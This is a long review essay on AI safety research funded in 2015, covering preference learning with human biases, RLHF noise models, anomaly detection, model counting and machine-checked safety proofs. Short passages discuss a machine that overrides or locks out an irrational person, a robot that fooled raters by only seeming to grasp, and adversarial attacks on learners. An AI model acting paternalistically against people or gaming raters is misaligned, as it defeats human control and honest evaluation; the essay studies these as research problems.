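The direct approach is to write the necessary assumptions into the algorithm, as Evans did, but the researcher may choose the wrong bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) gave the example of a graduate student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works through the night and still misses the deadline. An algorithm that expects hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and a machine that acted on this might delete the draft so that the student could write it again. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) found a similar problem with the usual assumption that people are rational. When people act partly on fast, automatic impulses, an algorithm that makes this assumption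 can recommend help that leaves them worse off.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead. They still needed assumptions, but chose milder ones. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that the person either plans fairly well or has known goals in some of those tasks. They simulated twelve kinds of planner, including Evans's Naive and Sophisticated ones, moving around small grids. They trained a neural network to imitate each planner, then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as observed. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a machine would collect if it acted on the inferred preferences.

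On average, the method that assumed perfect choices scored 67%, and the one that assumed random slips scored 80%. The method that learned the planner scored 90% when the network had first seen 7,000 examples with known goals. Without those examples, it scored 86% if the network started out as a good planner and about 3% if it didn't, a failure that Armstrong and Mindermann's result would predict.

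The drawback was that a neural network plans only approximately. For a person who plans perfectly, exact calculation scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their detailed results are less discouraging. When a Naive planner also made random slips, exact calculation that assumed perfect planning scored only 48%, while the network with known goals scored 98.5%. But the tests used only simulated people, and real people may not keep the same biases from one task to another.

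Biases can even make preferences easier to infer, if the algorithm models them correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which two prizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole regardless of which prize they prefer, so their behavior doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist reveals it by taking the risk and heading for the prize they prefer.

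Evidence other than behaviour might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagined a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win money and believe from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and believe from his confident manner that she will lose. Her call is the same in both cases, but if she were a computer program, the code would show whether it used the cards or the opponent's manner. This works only if the observer knows what each part of the code stands for, which is much harder to work out for a brain. Asking people what they want avoids that difficulty, but their answers can change with trivial things such as the order of the questions.

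A good model of human bias also creates a risk that a machine will override people's choices. In the off-switch game, a machine has less reason to defer to someone who chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that a machine that aims only to satisfy an irrational person's preferences gains by taking control away from that person. A machine that predicts Alice will give in at the doughnut shop could warn her, but it could just as well lock the door to stop her.

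### The noise model in current systems

The standard way of training language models on human feedback kept the noise model that Evans's project had criticised. It predicts which of two answers a rater will prefer by applying the formula for random slips to two options. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), developers typically fix the formula's noise parameter, here called β instead of α, at one value for every rater and comparison.

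The noise model leaves out temptation, which may do little harm, since a rater comparing two finished answers is not choosing between an immediate reward and a later one. Leaving out false beliefs is more serious. Raters rewarded a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object because they believed it had succeeded. Evans's model could represent that mistake, but the noise model cannot.

A fixed β also fails when most raters share a bias. In a well-known puzzle, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If three in four raters choose the wrong answer, the reward model fits their choices by scoring it (log 3)/β, or about 1.1/β, above the right one. Changing β changes the size of this gap, but the wrong answer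 still scores higher.

Horter and colleagues therefore let β vary. A language model estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

β = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. (This k has nothing to do with discounting.) Suspect choices get a β near 0 and have little influence on the reward model. The team trained a small language model on questions about 29 biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. It then answered 67.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before this training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β.

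The improvement depended on how well the judging model detected each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it detected best, and by at most one point for four that it could barely detect. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a normative assumption is unavoidable, and here it comes from the judging model. Relying on the model for this is reasonable for a probability puzzle with a right answer, but much less so for a question about values, where a choice discounted as biased may reflect a real preference. Horter and colleagues acknowledged the risk of paternalism, but said they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long documented a bias.

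The noise model has probably survived partly because it lets an observer infer how strongly people prefer one thing to another from how often they choose each. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, who work with Stuart Russell at Berkeley, studied people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the observer knows only that the viewer's choices become nearly optimal on average, copying the latest choice is enough to find the favourite, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the viewer likes everything else. If the choices instead settle into the noise model's pattern of random slips, with a known β, the observer can also infer those values from how often the viewer chooses each kind of film.

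The standard model also assumes that all raters share the same preferences, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out in a review of the statistics. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports that when raters' preferences differ, comparing pairs of answers cannot reveal the mix of preferences, but ranking three or more answers can.

A more basic doubt is whether a rater's answer expresses a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked, especially about values. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Evans's algorithm would not solve this problem, because it also assumes that a stable preference underlies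 behaviour. But removing inconsistent raters assumes that they have no opinion, and someone who gives different answers on different days may instead be torn between two opinions.

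## Learning algorithms that detect or withstand unfamiliar conditions

A model of human preferences, like any other learned model, can go wrong on inputs unlike its training examples. Six of the 2015 projects studied this problem for machine learning in general. Their investigators wanted to prove that, under stated conditions, a method would either work or signal that it could not. Such a proof is more useful when its conditions often hold and people can check them.

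Percy Liang of Stanford thought average accuracy was a poor measure of safety. "What is one to do with an 80 percent reliable system?" Liang asked in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, an interview with Revathi Kumar (2016). A user who cannot tell which 20 percent of the answers are wrong has to check them all.

### Estimating errors without the right answers

Engineers usually measure a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with correct answers. When conditions change, they often have plenty of new inputs but no correct answers for them. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) showed how to estimate the model's error without those answers if each input splits into three parts, or "views", that are independent of one another once the correct answer is fixed.

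A simple case shows why this works. Suppose three medical tests each report whether a patient is ill, and each test errs equally often on ill and healthy patients. Independence means that a mistake by one test makes a mistake by another no more likely. If tests 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Let a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect test. The formula then becomes 2 × agreement − 1 = a₁a₂. Suppose tests 1 and 2 agree on 74% of patients, tests 1 and 3 on 66%, and tests 2 and 3 on 62%. Then a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32 and a₂a₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8 and test 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for test 2 and 70% for test 3, and none of the calculations require the correct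 diagnoses.

Two tests would not be enough, because they give one equation with two unknowns. Even with three, a₁ = −0.8 fits the data as well as 0.8 does, so the tests might be right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The method therefore has to assume that the predictions are right more often than wrong. Steinhardt and Liang gave the example of a model that tells 0s from 1s. If the two digits swapped meanings, no amount of unlabelled data could reveal the swap.

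Dawid and Skene used agreement this way in 1979 for predictions that are either right or wrong. Steinhardt and Liang extended the idea to measures such as log loss, which penalises a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. Their method uses only averages of products of the views' scores, so it does not assume anything about how the scores are distributed. The new conditions can be very different from the old ones, provided the views are still independent. The number of unlabelled examples the method needs grows with the number of possible answers, roughly as the cube in practice, but not with the size of the model.

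They tested the method on handwritten digits. To make sure the views were independent, they built each image from three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images and then dimmed the test images by amounts that varied with distance from the centre. The estimated error stayed close to the true error as the distortion grew. Retraining the model on the unlabelled images made it worse when the distortion was slight, but when the distortion was severe, the retrained model did about as well as one trained on labelled images from the new conditions.

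Few real datasets have three independent views, and the method can fail badly without them. If tests 1 and 2 in the example always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every patient, and the calculation would give both an error rate of zero. Shared mistakes are especially likely in unfamiliar conditions, where a single cause such as fog can cause errors in several sensors at once. Steinhardt and Liang called the independence assumption the most restrictive part of their framework and left partly dependent views as an open question.

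### Answering only when every explanation agrees

A system can also avoid errors by declining to answer. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes a system that answers only if every model that fits the training data gives the same answer. If the true model is among those considered, a unanimous answer must be correct, even if an adversary chose the training examples.

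The system's task was to turn questions into database queries. Suppose it has seen three examples:

| Phrase | Query symbols |
|---|---|
| cities in Iowa | city, IA |
| cities in Ohio | city, OH |
| area of Iowa | area, IA |

The examples don't specify which word produces which symbol. The symbol "city" could come from "cities" or "in", and "area" could come from "area" or "of", so four dictionaries fit the examples. All four translate "area of Ohio" as area, OH, so the system gives that answer. They give different translations of "area in Ohio", so the system replies "don't know".

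Larger problems have too many dictionaries to check one by one. Khani and colleagues relaxed the problem by letting a word contribute fractions of a symbol. They then proved that checking two dictionaries, chosen with enough randomness, is enough. If any consistent dictionaries give different results for a question, these two will as well, with probability 1.

The system trained on 600 questions from GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography. It produced a complete query for only 59% of the other 280, but all of those queries were correct. The best existing system scored about 91% on both precision and the share of questions it got right. The theorem does not guarantee the new system's perfect precision here, because real language breaks the assumption that each phrase always contributes the same symbols. A system with a true error rate of nearly 2% could also get all of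 the roughly 165 answers right by luck.

Khani and colleagues suggested using the system as a first filter, with people handling the questions it does not answer. This is sensible for a narrow task with a simple structure. But a large neural network is far more flexible, and so many different settings of its parameters fit the same training data that it could answer almost no questions if all of them had to agree.

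### Finding inputs unlike the training data

Thomas Dietterich's team at Oregon State University worked on "unknown unknowns", the features of the world that a model leaves out. In its summary of the project, the Future of Life Institute contrasts these with "known unknowns", such as whether it will rain, which a model can represent with probabilities. The team proposed that AI systems monitor as many variables as possible, including ones that seem irrelevant to the task, to notice when something has changed.

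Anomaly detectors often do well with modest samples, even when they monitor many variables. This is surprising because, with enough variables, every data point is far from every other, so everything looks unusual. Estimating how likely each exact point is would also take an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2016), supported by FLI and the US defence research agency DARPA, offered an explanation.

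They observed that many detectors in effect track simple patterns instead of exact points. In computer security, for example, a pattern might be "this program reads the password file and opens a network connection". For each pattern h, the detector estimates

f(h) = P(h)/U(h),

where P(h) is how often the pattern occurs and U(h) is how often it would occur by chance. It raises an alarm if an input shows any pattern for which f(h) is below a threshold τ.

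With a finite number of patterns |H|, a sufficient number of training examples is

N ≥ (2/(ε²U²)) × ln(2|H|/δ),

where U is the smallest of the chance frequencies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the detector then catches every input that has a pattern at or below τ, and passes every input whose patterns are all above τ + ε. Inputs in between can go either way.

Comparing raw frequencies, for example, amounts to setting U to 1. With 1,000 patterns, a margin ε of 0.05 and a 5% risk of failure, about 8,500 examples are then enough. With a million patterns the figure rises only to about 14,000, because the formula depends on the logarithm of |H|. A detector can therefore check many more patterns with relatively few extra examples. Greater precision increases the number much more. To distinguish a pattern that occurs 0.1% of the time from one that occurs 0.2% of the time, ε must be 0.001, and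 even with 1,000 patterns the formula gives a figure of 21 million examples.

These are worst-case figures. On three test datasets with between 9 and 50 variables, performance levelled off after about 1,024 examples, but the detectors sometimes got worse with more data. Siddiqui and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between rare patterns and the cases labelled as anomalies. The mismatch limits the whole approach, because the theorem guarantees the detection of rare patterns, and a dangerous input may show only common ones.

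### Unknown categories and practice outliers

Two papers from Dietterich's circle extended this work in 2018. They appeared too late for FLI's published lists, so they are best treated as later work, although the grant may still have been running.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, considered a program that identifies insects in river samples and meets species it has never seen. They wanted it to flag, say, 95% of these "aliens" for a scientist to examine. The program has a clean collection of known species and an unlabelled collection in which a fraction α are aliens. A detector gives every specimen an anomaly score. Let F₀(t), Fₘ(t) and Fₐ(t) be the shares of the clean, mixed and alien specimens that score no higher than t. The mixed collection is a blend of the other two, so

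Fₐ(t) = [Fₘ(t) − (1 − α)F₀(t)]/α.

Suppose α is 10%, and that 90% of clean specimens and 81.5% of mixed ones score no higher than t. Then Fₐ(t) = (0.815 − 0.81)/0.1 = 0.05. An alarm for scores above t therefore catches 95% of the aliens, but it also flags 10% of specimens from known species. A weak detector would still catch 95% of the aliens, but it would need a lower threshold and would raise more false alarms.

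Dividing by α magnifies any error. If the true figure for the mixed collection were 82.5%, the detector would miss 15% of the aliens instead of 5%. The number of specimens needed therefore grows roughly as 1/α². For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 315,000 specimens in each collection when α is 10%, and about 35 million when it is 1%. This growth is not specific to the method, since even confirming that a dataset contains any anomalies takes a number of samples that grows at the same rate as α shrinks.

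The method also needs an upper limit on α, which scientists may be able to supply from experience. For cases where they cannot, a later journal version by Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues compared nine ways of estimating α from data. A more serious restriction is that future aliens must resemble those already in the mixed collection. The guarantee therefore does not cover a new kind of insect that reaches the river next year, which is closer to what most people would mean by an unknown unknown.

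Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave up guarantees for a method that works on large neural networks. Such networks often give confident answers to inputs that belong to none of their categories. The remedy is to train the network on its normal task while also showing it a large, varied set of unrelated examples, and to penalise it for favouring any category on those. The training loss is

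−log f_y(x) + λ H(U; f(x′)),

averaged over normal examples x with correct label y and outliers x′. Here f gives the network's probabilities, and H is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all the categories. The weight λ was 0.5 for images.

Outlier exposure trains a network on example outliers to make it less confident on new kinds of outlier too. At a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of outliers, a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories raised false alarms on 34.9% of normal images without outlier exposure and 9.5% with it. On a harder set with 200 categories, the rate fell from 66.3% to 14.0%. A network that read house numbers learned to flag emojis after seeing only natural photographs as outliers. Training on random noise did not help, because the network memorised what noise looked like.

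A false alarm rate of 9.5% is still high if outliers are rare. When one input in 1,000 is an outlier, a system with that rate raises about 100 false alarms for each outlier it catches. New outliers also may not resemble the ones used in training.

### Counting by repeated halving

Stefano Ermon's project at Stanford dealt with errors in calculating probabilities. A self-driving car may need the probability that a pedestrian will cross, given everything its model contains. Exact methods take too long on large models, and most fast approximations have no guaranteed limit on their error. The project proposed fast methods that would also provide what the Future of Life Institute's summary calls "certificates" of accuracy.

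Many such probabilities can be calculated by counting. Suppose a robot has front sensors A and B and rear sensors C and D, and can operate if at least one sensor in each pair works. Of the 16 combinations of working and broken sensors, 3 × 3 = 9 let it operate. If all 16 are equally likely, the robot can operate with probability 9/16. With 100 sensors there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to list.

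Random parity constraints avoid the list. For each sensor, toss a coin to decide whether to include it in the constraint. Then toss once more to decide whether the number of working sensors among those included must be odd or even. Whatever the combination, that last toss gives it exactly a 50% chance of passing. Each constraint therefore halves the number of combinations on average. One possible run for the robot goes like this:

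| Constraint added | Combinations left | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | |
| An odd number of A and C work | 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| An even number of B, C and D work | 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| An odd number of A and B work | 1 | 1 × 8 = 8 |

In a large problem, the computer only has to check whether any combination is left after m constraints. Search programs are often good at this, even when there are very many possibilities. If the true count is S, the expected number left is μ = S/2ᵐ. The chance that any are left is at most μ. The chance that none are left is at most 1/μ, because any two combinations pass or fail these constraints independently.

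So if the search finds a combination, S is probably at least 2ᵐ/8, since a smaller count would leave one to find less than an eighth of the time. If the search finds none, S is probably at most 8 × 2ᵐ, since a larger count would leave none less than an eighth of the time. Repeating the test enough times with fresh constraints and taking the majority result makes the chance of error as small as the user wants. A factor of eight in either direction is crude, but the same approach can give tighter limits with more computation.

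These constraints are hard to search because each includes about half of the variables. A search program cannot check a constraint over 50 sensors until it has assigned values to all 50. Shorter constraints are easier to search, but they weaken the guarantee. Two combinations that differ in one sensor pass or fail together unless the constraint includes that sensor. Shorter constraints omit more sensors, so similar combinations tend to survive together and the estimate varies more. Ermon's group addressed this trade-off in *Closing the gap between short and long XORs for model counting* (2016), one of four papers FLI lists for the project. Another of the four studied ways to divide up the possibilities other than parity constraints.

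Such a certificate covers only the calculation, so the answer can still be wrong if the car's model of how pedestrians behave is wrong.

### Worst cases, attacks and doubtful images

Brian Ziebart's project in Chicago used a model that assumes the worst that could be true of new cases, given everything observed so far, and makes the prediction that does best in that worst case. The model can be confident where plentiful training examples limit how bad the worst case can be, but it moves towards even odds where examples are scarce and almost anything could be true.

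In a version that Anqi Liu and Ziebart published in 2014, the method raises the odds to the power w, where w is how common an input was in training divided by how common it is in use. If the odds for a familiar patient would be 19 to 1 (95%), the odds for a patient of a type ten times rarer in training than in use fall to 19^0.1, or about 1.3 to 1 (57%). *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (2016), which is on FLI's list, extended the approach to predicting quantities. The approach depends on a good estimate of w and on the covariate shift assumption, which here means that the same symptoms still indicate the same illnesses. With many variables, nearly every new case can look rare, and the model's predictions may become too uncertain to be useful.

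Benjamin Rubinstein of Melbourne planned software for testing learning systems against attackers. An attacker might disguise an input, such as a spam email, or corrupt the examples a filter learns from. Rubinstein proposed treating both as optimisation problems, in which the software searches for the smallest change that does the most damage. Automatic differentiation, which calculates how a program's output responds to each part of its input, would let one tool generate attacks on many kinds of model. The approach was sound, but FLI lists no such tool among the round's software releases. Passing such a test shows only that a system withstood one method of attack.

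Fuxin Li wanted to predict when an image-recognition network would be wrong. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible images, and a network is reliable only near the part it has learned. Li proposed to use a new image's distance from that part as a measure of confidence, so that a robot could avoid a dangerous manoeuvre when its confidence was low. The project also covered ways to reduce the manual adjustment needed in training, which would help any user of neural networks but is only loosely related to safety.

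### How much was new, and what lasted

Open Philanthropy worried that grantees would continue their existing research and call it safety work, a concern that applies to some of these projects more than others. Ermon had worked on parity constraints as a doctoral student, and Ziebart had published the core of the worst-case method before the competition opened. Rubinstein had co-written a study of attacks on spam filters in 2009. All three would probably have continued this research without FLI, though perhaps more slowly.

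Dietterich's team had also been working on anomaly detection before the grant, and had published a set of benchmarks in 2013. The outline of a 2016 talk by Dietterich, Fern and colleagues, *Anomaly Detection*, lists the rare-pattern theory alongside work on benchmarks, explanations and expert feedback. The theory was new. The team had also proposed to develop agents that act cautiously when their models are incomplete, but its only paper on FLI's list does not deal with action.

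Liang's project shows the strongest evidence of a change in direction. The group already had the mathematical tools for the three-view method, and Liang had co-written the leading system for GeoQuery, but asking when a system can be certain was a different goal from raising its average score. Liang and Jacob Steinhardt also helped organise a 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning, which Open Philanthropy judged good for the field. From July 2017, Open Philanthropy supported Liang's safety research with $1,337,600 over four years, about five times the FLI award.

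Outlier exposure has lasted best of the specific methods, and new detectors are still commonly compared with it. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) studied how well it works with only a few outlier images, or even one. Parity constraints are also still used, notably in the counting program ApproxMC, but another group introduced that program in 2013, so its success owes little to the grant.

The other projects' aims have outlasted their algorithms. Researchers still test neural networks by searching for the most damaging small change to an input, but the methods they use spread mainly through other groups' work. Worst-case training was one of the aims in Liang's proposal, and in 2019 Shiori Sagawa, Liang and colleagues published a method that trains a network to do well on whichever group of examples it handles worst. They found that large networks benefited only with unusually strong measures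 against overfitting, because a network that fits every training example perfectly already does as well as it can on every group in the training data. Developers also want language models to say "I don't know", but they train for this with examples and rewards, which provide no guarantee like the one Khani and colleagues proved for their much simpler system.

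## Software with machine-checked proofs

Most of the proofs described so far are about algorithms on paper, and readers have to check them by hand. Two of the 2015 projects aimed to produce proofs that a computer can check. André Platzer's project at Carnegie Mellon dealt with machines that move, such as cars and aircraft, and Alex Aiken's at Stanford dealt with the mathematical software inside AI systems.

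### Proving that every run is safe

A car's software makes decisions at separate moments, but the car moves continuously in between. Engineers call this combination a hybrid system. Platzer's differential dynamic logic describes such a system as a short program that mixes ordinary commands with differential equations, which give the rates at which position and speed change. Its typical safety statement is

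Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

Ctrl is the controller's decision and Plant is the motion that follows. The star means that this cycle repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So if the conditions in Init hold at the start, the system is safe whichever permitted actions the controller chooses and however long it runs.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a short example about a train, which works equally well for a car approaching a stop sign. The car is d metres from the sign and has speed v. It can brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A, and it makes a new decision at least every T seconds. Stopping from speed v takes v²/2B metres. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

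vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ d.

The first two terms are the distance it covers while accelerating for T seconds, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop.

Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 5 m/s², accelerates at 2 m/s² and decides once a second. It can stop in 40 metres. If it accelerates for a second, it covers 21 metres and then needs 48.4 metres to stop, so it may accelerate only if the sign is at least 69.4 metres away. A rule that compared the remaining distance with the current stopping distance would let the car accelerate 60 metres from the sign and overshoot it by 9.4 metres. A car that decided ten times a second would need only 42.8 metres to accelerate safely.

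The proof depends on finding an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. Here the invariant is v²/2B ≤ d, which means the car can still stop in time. Braking preserves it because each metre of braking shortens the stopping distance by a metre. The test ensures that accelerating preserves it too. While the condition holds, d cannot be negative, so the car has not passed the sign. The proof works for all positive values of A, B and T.

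### KeYmaera X and proof certificates

Platzer's group constructs such proofs in a program called KeYmaera X. A person or an automatic search proposes the steps, and a small core checks each one. According to *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (Creighton, 2018), the correctness of a proof depended on 66,000 lines of code in the older KeYmaera but depends on only about 2,000 in KeYmaera X, although the whole program is about as large as before. A bug outside the core may stop the program from finding a proof, but cannot make it accept a false one. The team could therefore automate the search much more boldly.

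Platzer's group presented KeYmaera X at a conference in August 2015, a month before most of the FLI projects began, so the grant did not create it. Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, credits the grant with supporting the first public release of the source code and new "tactics", small programs that carry out common proof steps. Some of these replace one part of a long formula with an equivalent without taking the rest apart. The team tried them on parts of the existing safety proof for the ACAS X aircraft system, because the grant aimed to reduce the effort such proofs take. Kumar gives no figure for the effort saved. Platzer also taught an undergraduate course with KeYmaera X, and the team improved the tool after watching students use it.

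KeYmaera X originally kept no record of how it had reached a result, so nobody else could check the steps. *A Logic of Proofs for Differential Dynamic Logic* (Fulton and Platzer, 2016) provided a way to write them down. Its acknowledgements list FLI's 2015 programme and two US government agencies. In the extended logic, e : φ means "e is a proof of φ". If e proves "ψ implies φ" and d proves ψ, then the combination e • d proves φ. A complete certificate lists every axiom and arithmetic fact used and how they fit together, so a user can check a colleague's proof without repeating the search or trusting the colleague.

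The first checker was not very independent because it ran on KeYmaera X's own core, and users had to write the certificates by hand. Rose Bohrer led the student work on a later project. Her *KeYmaera X Verification* describes how the team proved the logic sound in Isabelle, a separate proof program, while collaborators did the same in Coq. The team then built a verified checker and a tool that exports certificates. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes how they turned verified models into machine code and ran it on a small ground robot. They used CakeML, a language with a verified compiler that Ramana Kumar, another 2015 grantee, had helped to create.

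### Restricting a reinforcement learner

A verified controller often allows more than one action. In the example, the car may either brake or accelerate at 80 metres from the sign, and the proof gives no reason to prefer either. A reinforcement learner can choose between them, for instance to save time or fuel.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), restricted a learner with two checks that KeYmaera X generates from a verified model. A controller monitor tests whether the verified controller would allow a proposed action. A model monitor tests whether the last movement fitted the model's equations. As long as the movement fitted, the learner may choose only among allowed actions. Fulton and Platzer proved that if the motion always fits the model, the system stays safe both during and after training. This is a large advantage over ordinary reinforcement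 learning, in which an agent may have to crash before it learns to avoid crashes.

If the motion stops fitting the model, the algorithm lifts the restriction and lets the learner try any action, because actions that are safe in a wrong model may be dangerous in reality. The guarantee then no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. When the model was accurate, the restricted learner found safe policies sooner than an unrestricted one. When the model was inaccurate, they rewarded the learner for returning to conditions the model did describe, and it entered fewer unsafe states. They called these results preliminary.

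The later paper *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), funded by DARPA, gives the learner several models, each with its own safety proof. The learner may take only actions that every remaining model allows, and it discards a model when the observed motion contradicts it. Suppose the car might be on a wet road, where it brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5. The wet-road model allows acceleration only at 81.5 metres or more, so at 75 metres the car may not accelerate until it has ruled that model out. One version of the algorithm chooses actions that help eliminate models. The approach still requires at least one of the original models to be accurate.

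Feng and colleagues replaced the list of models with unknown quantities, such as how strongly a train responds to its controls. The train starts with cautious limits on these quantities and relaxes them as it takes measurements. Because the measurements are noisy, safety is guaranteed only with high probability, and only if the designers have described the noise correctly.

All these monitors need numerical values for quantities such as position and speed, but many learners work directly from sensor data such as camera images. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapted the approach to such learners, using the controller monitor without the model monitor. If the vision system overestimates the distance to the stop sign, even a correct monitor will allow a dangerous action.

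### Certigrad

Aiken's proposal was about bugs that can go unnoticed. A machine-learning program with a faulty part often keeps working, only less well, and engineers may blame noisy data or a poor choice of model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* page, the project planned to verify four algorithms for probabilistic inference, which update beliefs based on evidence.

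Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) verified a different kind of algorithm in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*. Their system, Certigrad, calculates how to adjust a model during training. The paper acknowledges an FLI grant but does not name Aiken, and Percy Liang held a separate FLI grant. The work probably came from Aiken's project, because its aims and method closely match Aiken's proposal, whereas Liang's does not mention machine-checked proofs. Either way, it is an output of the 2015 round, because it appeared before FLI opened its second competition.

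Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of error. To do this, the program needs the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. In some models the loss is an average over random choices, so the program estimates the gradient from samples. Selsam and colleagues proved that these estimates are unbiased:

E[estimated gradient] = ∇E[loss].

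Here E is the average over the random choices and ∇ is the gradient. A single estimate may be too high or too low, but the estimates have no systematic error.

They wrote both the program and the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A small example from the paper shows how this exposes bugs. The function log(1 + eˣ) has the derivative eˣ/(1 + eˣ), but a programmer might write 1/(1 + eˣ) by mistake. A test at x = 0 would miss the error, because both formulas give ½. In Lean, the programmer has to prove that the two are equal for every x. The proof gets stuck at

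1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ),

which reveals the error and also the correct formula. While building Certigrad, Selsam and colleagues found two bugs this way in code that stores intermediate results. They also found that their theorem had left out several necessary conditions, for example that certain functions can be differentiated.

Certigrad takes standard facts of calculus as axioms instead of deriving them. This saves work, but a single false axiom can make every statement provable. For instance, if x/x = 1 held even for x = 0, it would follow that 0 = 1. The team deliberately used some unsound axioms in the first draft and corrected them later. The corrections added conditions to the theorem but required no changes to the program.

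The theorem is about exact real numbers, whereas computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds them. Certigrad also uses Eigen, a fast library that has no such proof, for its matrix calculations. Even an exact gradient would not ensure that the trained model behaves well, since the training data may be misleading or the loss may measure the wrong thing.

Proofs do not slow a program down, because the computer checks them once, during development. When the team trained a small model on images of handwritten digits, its loss fell as fast as it did with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and each pass through the data took 7% longer. Both programs ran on two ordinary processor cores, so the result may not apply to the specialised chips that train large models.

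Certigrad was a demonstration, but others are still pursuing its goal. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (2026) also addresses the problem of calculating derivatives with a proof that they are correct. *TorchLean* (2026) is a broader system for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean 4, a later version of the language.

### The limits of specifications

A proof covers a specification and a model of the world, and either can be wrong. Suppose the car in the example reaches an icy road, where it can brake at only 2 m/s². At 70 metres from the sign, the verified controller lets it accelerate. A second later it has 49 metres left and needs 121 to stop. The model monitor would reveal the ice when the car braked, but by then no action could stop it in time. The specification also requires only that the car stop before the sign, so a car that hit a pedestrian ten metres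 earlier would satisfy it.

The same problem arises with neural networks. A proof may show that small changes to an image cannot alter a network's answer. But *TorchLean* points out that if the proof describes a slightly different network from the one in use, it is valid only for the network it describes.

Researchers who want quantitative safety guarantees for advanced AI accept that a proof is only as good as its assumptions, and they argue that those assumptions should be explicit. Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate others can audit. Experts can then examine the model and the specification separately from the AI. If the model includes uncertainty, the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of perfect safety.

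This is a good reply for trains and aircraft, because engineers understand their physics well and can measure it. It is much weaker for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how they will respond or a formula for which effects on them are acceptable. Stating these assumptions explicitly would usefully show how uncertain they are, but it would not supply the missing knowledge.

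### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the work of writing proofs was a serious obstacle too. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5, a since-superseded OpenAI language model, to write proofs for KeYmaera X. GPT-5 proposes a proof script, KeYmaera X runs it and reports where the script fails, and GPT-5 summarises the lessons so far before trying again.

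The team tried this on five difficult problems, with a budget of $24 for each. KeYmaera X's existing automation solved none of them, and the new method solved all five. One, about cooling a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days. Another was to determine whether a forest department can keep predators and prey above minimum numbers forever if it can add animals only at unpredictable intervals. The department can do this by topping both populations up to the level at which they stay constant, provided neither starts too high. When GPT-5 was given the full list of its earlier attempts instead of summaries, it solved only two of the problems. The team also used GPT-5 to work out rules for safe control that the user had left unspecified, and this succeeded in four of the five cases.

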